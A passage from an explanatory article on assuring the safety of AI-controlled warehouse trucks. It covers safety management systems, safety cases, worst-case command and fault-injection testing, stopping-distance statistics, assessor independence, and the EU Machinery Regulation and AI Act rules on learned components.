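The United States is moving more slowly. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on an update to its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on SMSs and safety cases. In 2019 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make safety self-assessments compulsory for companies that test automated vehicles on public roads.

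### Paperwork and accidents

Critics object that an SMS can produce documents without making anyone safer. A technician under pressure can complete a test sheet without running the tests, and an auditor who reads only the sheet won't notice. This worry is more serious when rules rely on an SMS instead of fixed tests.

Proposed edits to the UN guidance give the critics some support. One, described by GlobalAutoRegs, would replace a sentence about "effective communication channels" with one about the existence of such channels. Another would replace the expectation that a company actively develops its people's competence with one that it has and maintains training plans. The stated aim is to streamline the text, but an auditor can confirm that a training plan exists without assessing the staff it covers.

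Research weakly suggests that safety management systems reduce accidents. Robson and colleagues reviewed studies of occupational safety management systems in 2007. Most results were positive, but the evidence was insufficient for them to recommend for or against the systems. A 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that well-implemented systems were associated with better safety, but it found few good studies and no agreement on which parts mattered most. Companies that invest in a safety management system may also be more careful in other ways, which makes the system's effect hard to isolate.

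California requires employers to have a written injury prevention programme. In 2012 Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND found that inspectors often checked only the document. When inspectors looked further and cited employers for failing to train workers, correct hazards or investigate accidents, injury rates at those workplaces fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Some of that fall may have happened anyway, because workplaces that attract attention after a bad year often have a better one next.

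Levine, Toffel and Johnson avoided this problem in another study published in 2012 by using inspections that California had assigned at random. Injury rates were 9.4% lower at the inspected workplaces than at similar workplaces without an inspection. This is good evidence that outside checks of actual working conditions reduce injuries, but it does not show how much an SMS adds. None of these studies concerned AI-controlled machines.

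The main reason for an SMS at the warehouse is therefore the specific tasks it assigns. If nobody tests the edge sensor, its probability of failure rises, regardless of the research on management systems in general. An auditor can check whether people do these tasks by picking an expired bypass permit at random, walking to the truck named on it and putting a cardboard box in front of the scanner.

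## Judging whether the protection holds

An auditor can use a cardboard box to check whether one scanner works on one day. An assessor deciding whether all fifty trucks may run among people also needs to know why the scanner is the right protection, what else the trucks depend on and what could make the arrangement fail. Engineers set this out in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the new UN rules require of carmakers.

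### Building the truck's safety case

The top claim might read: "When the fifty trucks carry pallets indoors at up to 1.5 metres per second, on level concrete, dry or wet, in aisles at least 3 metres wide and among trained adult staff, the risk to people stays within the limits in the company's policy." The case covers a truck only while all of these conditions hold, so it does not cover one that the company sends across the yard.

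Below the top claim stands a claim for each core requirement, with its evidence and the facts that would defeat it.

| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list covers how people use the trucks | Hazard analyses, near-miss reports | A task nobody listed, such as pulling plastic wrap out of a wheel |
| The truck stops before it reaches a person in its path | Stopping tests, PFH calculation, scanner certificate | Worn brakes, oil on the floor, a person who appears too close |
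| The truck does not drive over the dock edge | Trials and proof tests of the edge sensor | Late tests, or a planner that heads for the edge more often |
| A raised load stays up when the power fails | Tests of the valve and brake | A load heavier than the tested one |
| The planner cannot weaken these functions | Worst-case command tests, review of the wiring and network | A new cable, a shared program, a changed setting |
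| The company notices when an assumption fails | Indicators, audits | Nobody reads the charts |

Looking for facts that would defeat a claim can change the design. A truck at full speed cannot stop in time for a person who steps out from a rack just ahead, so the claim that it will stop in time is false. Limiting its speed near openings between racks fixes this, but the safety case must then also include the claim that the safety controller always knows where the openings are. The evidence might be fixed markers on the racks and a test that removes one of them.

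Many engineers draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a set of symbols developed at the University of York for claims, assumptions and evidence. The tree makes unsupported claims easier to spot, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is good, so the assessor has to test the truck.

### Sending the worst possible commands

The planner's influence comes first, because if the safety channel depends on the planner in some hidden way, every other result holds only for the present version. A technician unplugs the planner's computer, connects a test computer to the same sockets and, in a closed aisle with dummies in place of people, sends whatever a planner could send:

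- full speed towards a dummy, a rack or the dock edge
- full steering lock at top speed with a raised load
- the last valid command over and over, as a crashed program might send it
- malformed messages, or enough messages to overload the network
- requests to shrink the protective field, acknowledge a fault or release the brakes.

Random commands are a poor test of the protection because they rarely combine into the most dangerous sequence. A better generator keeps the sequences that brought the truck closest to the dummy and tries variations of them, first in simulation.

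Suppose the safety controller cuts the drive power only above 1.65 metres per second, so that small fluctuations around the 1.5 limit do not stop the truck. The generator holds the truck just below 1.65. At that speed the truck needs 1.86 metres to stop instead of 1.58, and the protective field for a person walking towards it has to be 5.18 metres long instead of 4.66. The engineers had calculated the field from the speed the planner was meant to keep, when they should have used the speed the safety controller enforces. Years of normal operation would not reveal this mistake, because the planner never drives faster than 1.5.

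The generator can also drive at the dock edge on every trip. The edge sensor will probably stop the truck each time, but the assessor should not record an unqualified pass. We assumed that the sensor develops a hidden dangerous failure once in 50 years. If the planner always heads for the edge, the truck will fall on its next approach after such a failure. Each truck would then fall about once in 50 years, and the fleet would lose about one truck a year. The company accepts only one fall per truck in a thousand years. The protection at the dock therefore depends on the planner rarely heading for the edge, and the safety case must state this. A gate that opens only for loading would remove most of this dependence.

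A test generator cannot try every command sequence, since even 100 possible commands give 10²⁰ sequences of ten. The main evidence is that the design prevents any command from turning the motor once safe torque off has acted. The tests are meant to reveal mistakes in that argument, such as a forgotten cable. If they reveal none, the result also applies to later planners that use the same connections, as long as the demand rates stay within their limits.

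### Injecting faults

Next the assessor breaks things on purpose.

| Injected fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| A scanner wire cut, or connected to 24 volts | The truck stops, or does not start |
| One recorded scan played back repeatedly while the truck moves | The safety controller detects the frozen readings and stops the truck |
| A voltage dip of a twentieth of a second, then a slow recovery | The brakes close, and the truck stays still until someone restarts it |
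| Scanner messages delayed by 0.2 seconds | The safety controller treats the late message as a stop signal |
| One of two brake relays bridged so that it cannot open | The other relay closes the brakes, and the truck does not restart |

The assessor should test the power supply with a sagging battery as well as a sudden cut. Designers usually plan for the sudden cut, but a sagging battery may reset one of the safety controller's processors and leave the other running. The assessor should also inject a second fault while an undetected one is still present, because two relays can weld one after the other if the first weld goes unnoticed.

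Suppose the assessor injects 300 faults and the safety channel catches them all. If the channel catches a share p of all faults, the chance of this result is p³⁰⁰. For p = 0.99 that is 4.9%, so the test supports a detection rate of at least about 99% at 95% confidence. The 3/T rule gives the same answer, with at most 3/300, or 1%, of faults missed.

The test doesn't support a higher rate than that. A channel that misses one fault in 200 would still have a 22% chance of catching all 300. To claim 99.9%, the assessor would need about 3,000 faults without a miss. A single miss among the 300 would lower the supported rate to 98.4%.

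Even the 99% assumes that the 300 faults are a fair sample of those that will occur. If the assessor injected thirty kinds of fault ten times each, and each kind always gives the same result, the effective sample is thirty, which supports only about 90%. The assessor should draw the faults in proportion to how often each part fails, and the channel's designers should not choose them, because they will think of the faults they designed for. The detection rate also covers only the kinds of fault on the list. If an engineer miscalculated the protective field, the channel will carry out the wrong stop even when it works as designed.

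### Measuring stops and trying the bypasses

The calculated stopping distance of 1.58 metres depends on assumptions about the brakes and floor, so testers have to measure the actual distance with the heaviest load, on wet concrete, with the brakes at their wear limit and at the highest speed the safety controller permits. A tape measure or an external camera is better than the truck's own wheel sensor, which reads zero if the wheel locks while the truck is still sliding.

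Suppose a truck makes twenty test stops from 1.5 metres per second. The stopping distances average 1.48 metres, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and the longest is 1.57 metres. The truck fails even though every stop is within the limit. If the distances follow a bell curve, standard tables for twenty measurements put the distance that covers 99% of stops, with 95% confidence, at 3.3 standard deviations above the average. That is 1.64 metres, which exceeds the limit, so the company needs better brakes, a lower speed or a longer field. An assessor who compared only the average with the limit would have passed the truck with 10 centimetres to spare.

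The assessor then tries the bypasses that people actually use: taping over the scanner, wedging the enabling switch in its half-pressed position, holding a spare key or magnet to a door switch, leaving the truck in maintenance mode at the end of a shift, and entering the supplier's default password on the settings page. Giving a technician a real job, such as freeing plastic wrap from a wheel, also helps show whether the work can be done in reasonable time with every safeguard on. If it can't, someone on the night shift has probably found a way around the safeguards, and the assessor should ask them about it.

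### Who the assessor is

Independence means that the assessor neither did the work nor gains from a favourable result. IEC 61508 calls for a separate person, department or organisation, with greater separation as the required safety level and the possible harm increase. In the warehouse, an engineer from another site could assess a new planner, but not if both sites report to the same head of logistics.

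An assessor with no financial interest can still share the designers' mistakes. If the designers made a wrong assumption about wet floors, an assessor who helped write the requirements, or who tests only on the maker's recordings, will miss it too. Assessors should choose some tests themselves, see both failed and passed tests, and be free to publish a refusal to approve the system inside the company without the project manager's consent.

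Having a formally independent adviser did not prevent the loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case from its maker, BAE Systems. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for over thirty years. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the result without having read the reports.

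Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases on related grounds. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is, and she would rather they looked for ways it is unsafe. Her objection is sound, but it applies to one-sided cases. The company can answer it by paying someone to write a case that the trucks will kill a person within five years, and by making the safety case's authors reply to each point.

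Weak cases have some recognisable signs:

- The claim has no limits, as in "the truck is safe".
- The evidence concerns something else, such as accuracy per image where the claim is about whole encounters with people.
- The argument runs in a circle. The planner must be good because the scanner seldom stops it, and the scanner's rare demands are credible because the planner is good.
- The test records contain no failures, which usually means that people discarded them or stopped at easy tests.
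- The evidence belongs to an earlier version of the planner, the floor or the brakes.
- Hazards remain open after the release date.

A quick check is to pick one claim and trace it back to the raw measurements. Another is to ask the people who made the claim what result would have made them withdraw it. If they can't name one, the tests were probably not designed to find problems.

### What European machinery law requires

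In the European Union, the company's own judgement is not always enough. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It covers the truck but not ordinary cars or aircraft, which have their own laws. Machines lawfully placed on the market before that date may stay on sale.

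Several of its requirements match tests described above. Neither errors in the control logic nor the loss or return of power may lead to hazardous situations. Users must be able to test the safety functions. The machine must identify its installed safety software and collect evidence when anyone changes it. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload.

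For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation also limits remote supervisors to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position, and only when they can see its working area and when its protective devices are operational. The machine must carry out its safety functions itself even when following a supervisor's order, so a supervisor who restarts a truck from a screen cannot override its scanner.

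Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but for six categories a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a member state, must take part. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists these categories, two of which concern machine learning. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The other is machines with such systems built in, for which the notified body examines only the learning system.

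A notified body can assess a product by examining the design and a specimen, by approving and auditing the manufacturer's whole quality system, or by checking each unit. The European Union bars notified bodies from designing, selling, owning, using or maintaining the products they assess, and from advising on them. Their assessors' pay must not depend on the number of assessments they carry out or on the results. The manufacturer still pays the body's fee, so some commercial pressure remains.

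Person-detecting devices and logic units for safety functions, such as the truck's scanner and safety controller, belong to an intermediate group. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards (standards the EU has officially recognised) that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise, these products need a notified body too.

Customers can take on a manufacturer's duties by modifying a machine. The law treats the warehouse company as the manufacturer if it makes a change that the truck's maker did not plan, and the change creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective devices and an altered safety control system. Raising the speed to 2 metres per second and fitting a longer-range scanner could meet this test. Retraining the planner each month should not meet it, particularly if the maker has planned for retraining in the documentation.

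### The move out of the AI Act's main regime

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including rules on training data, human oversight, record-keeping and incident reports. An AI system in a product is high-risk if the product requires third-party assessment and the system is either a safety component or the product itself.

Machinery was previously in Section A of the Act's Annex I, which lists the product laws to which those duties apply directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved it to Section B. For Section B products, the Act still determines which systems are high-risk, but most of its duties no longer apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2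 August 2028. In the meantime, if a manufacturer follows harmonised standards under the AI Act, its high-risk AI is presumed to meet the machinery requirements.

The rules are fairly clear for an AI that is part of a safety function and keeps learning in service. It is classed as high-risk, and from January 2027 a notified body must assess it. It must stay within its defined task and movement space, people must be able to correct it at all times, and it may not change its own rules in a way that could create a hazard. The manufacturer must also enable recording of its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

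An AI outside the safety functions, such as the truck's planner, does not trigger the notified-body rule, even if it keeps learning, because it does not ensure a safety function. It may still be a safety component under the AI Act, because the European Union's new definition covers anything whose failure endangers people or property, as well as anything meant to prevent or reduce risks to them. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports the Commission's example of a program that improves combustion in a household gas appliance. Although the program's purpose is efficiency, it counts as a safety component because its failure could cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning.

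By that test, a planner would be a safety component if its errors could make the truck run somebody over, but there is a good argument that it would not be one if its errors only made the scanner stop the truck. The worst-case command tests are therefore legal as well as engineering evidence. The planner is probably not high-risk either way, because the truck as a whole is not in a category that requires third-party assessment.

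### A model frozen before sale

Most learned components are trained in the factory and then stay fixed. The law does not define "self-evolving", and Cristal Standards (2025), a blog on technical standards, calls it an open question whether the term covers these components.

The wording of the Machinery Regulation favours leaving frozen networks off its list of six categories. Manufacturers must consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after it reaches the market, and a frozen network does not evolve after that point. But the purpose of the list favours including frozen networks that detect people. A dangerous category belongs on the list if, for instance, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain, and both are true of these networks. The narrower reading, which leaves them out, seems more likely to prevail, but a manufacturer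 that relies on it without asking the authorities is taking a risk.

The question may matter little for a frozen detector sold as a separate device. Because it is a device for detecting people, the manufacturer can avoid assessment by a notified body only by following harmonised standards for every relevant requirement. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under that regulation, and ISO/IEC's planned specification on AI and functional safety (TS 22440) is not a substitute.

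Whether "self-evolving" covers frozen models matters most when a truck's maker builds a frozen network into the braking system. The category for person-detecting devices seems to cover only products sold separately. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen models, no category applies, and the maker may assess the network without an outside body. The network would then also fall outside the high-risk class, because nothing would require third-party assessment.

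| AI on the truck | Who assesses it | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Planner outside the safety functions | The manufacturer | Probably not |
| Network in a safety function that keeps learning | A notified body | Yes |
| Frozen person detector sold separately | A notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything | Yes, on the Commission's draft guidelines |
| Frozen network built into the truck's braking | Unclear: a notified body if "self-evolving" includes it, otherwise the manufacturer | Depends on the same question |

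A manufacturer with suitable standards could self-assess the detector in the third row. According to Mondaq, under the draft guidelines a product remains in the high-risk class even if its manufacturer chooses self-assessment.

An assessor does not have to wait for a court to settle the matter, because the safety case needs the same evidence about missed encounters regardless of who signs the declaration or whether the network is frozen.

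### Less duplication or a gap in protection

The argument for moving the duties on machinery to another law is that one machine should not go through two sets of rules for the same risk. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one conformity assessment for the AI component under the AI Act and another for the complete machine. The duties remain under the other law, but how much protection they give will depend on what the Commission writes. For the truck, a single assessment also has a technical advantage, because the danger depends on the brakes, the floor and the network together.

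Two writers from the European Trade Union Confederation argue the opposite in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI caused the failure. They object that workers may have to wait until August 2028 for AI-specific safeguards, that standards can't create protections the law does not contain, and that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could one day exclude such a braking system.

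The present definition still includes a brake meant to prevent collisions. The complaint about the waiting period is also weaker than it sounds, because moving machinery out of Section A adds no delay if the Commission meets its deadline. The same amending regulation postponed the AI Act's duties for all AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, which is also the date by which the replacement must apply. The postponement makes workers wait a year longer, but they would have waited just as long if machinery had stayed in Section A.

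If it doesn't, the unions' concern becomes serious. The duties would have taken effect automatically under the old arrangement, but now nothing replaces them until the Commission acts, and it has some freedom in deciding which requirements are "relevant".

The claim in Social Europe that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations goes too far, since the regulation already has rules on recording decisions and limiting movement. But the recording rule applies to self-evolving systems, so it might not cover the forklift's brake if the brake's network is frozen. Even where the data exist, the regulation provides for them only so that an authority can check compliance, and it gives drivers and safety representatives no right to see them. The Commission could close both gaps in the new requirements by explicitly covering frozen networks and giving accident investigators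 and worker representatives access to the data.

### How aviation authorities treat learned components

Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, so a manufacturer of a learned component cannot simply assess itself. The European Union's 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The Act's duties do not bind aircraft makers directly, and machinery makers are now in much the same position.

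In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed technical specifications for trustworthy AI, building on guidance from 2024. That guidance covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and models that stop learning before approval. It calls for evidence at each stage, from the operating domain and the training data to the behaviour of the finished model on its processor.

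The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its approach to AI in a non-binding 2024 roadmap. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. The FAA wants to begin with low-risk uses and expand from there as experience grows, and it prefers to work within existing aviation rules. An American applicant with an unusual design reaches an agreement with the FAA on how to show compliance for that project.

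Europe is thus further along in writing general specifications for AI, while the American approach leaves more to each project. Both sides agree that a frozen model needs its own evidence and that freezing it is no reason to skip outside review, a point that machinery law leaves open. Engineers from both sides have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, which matters because manufacturers usually want to sell the same aircraft on both continents.
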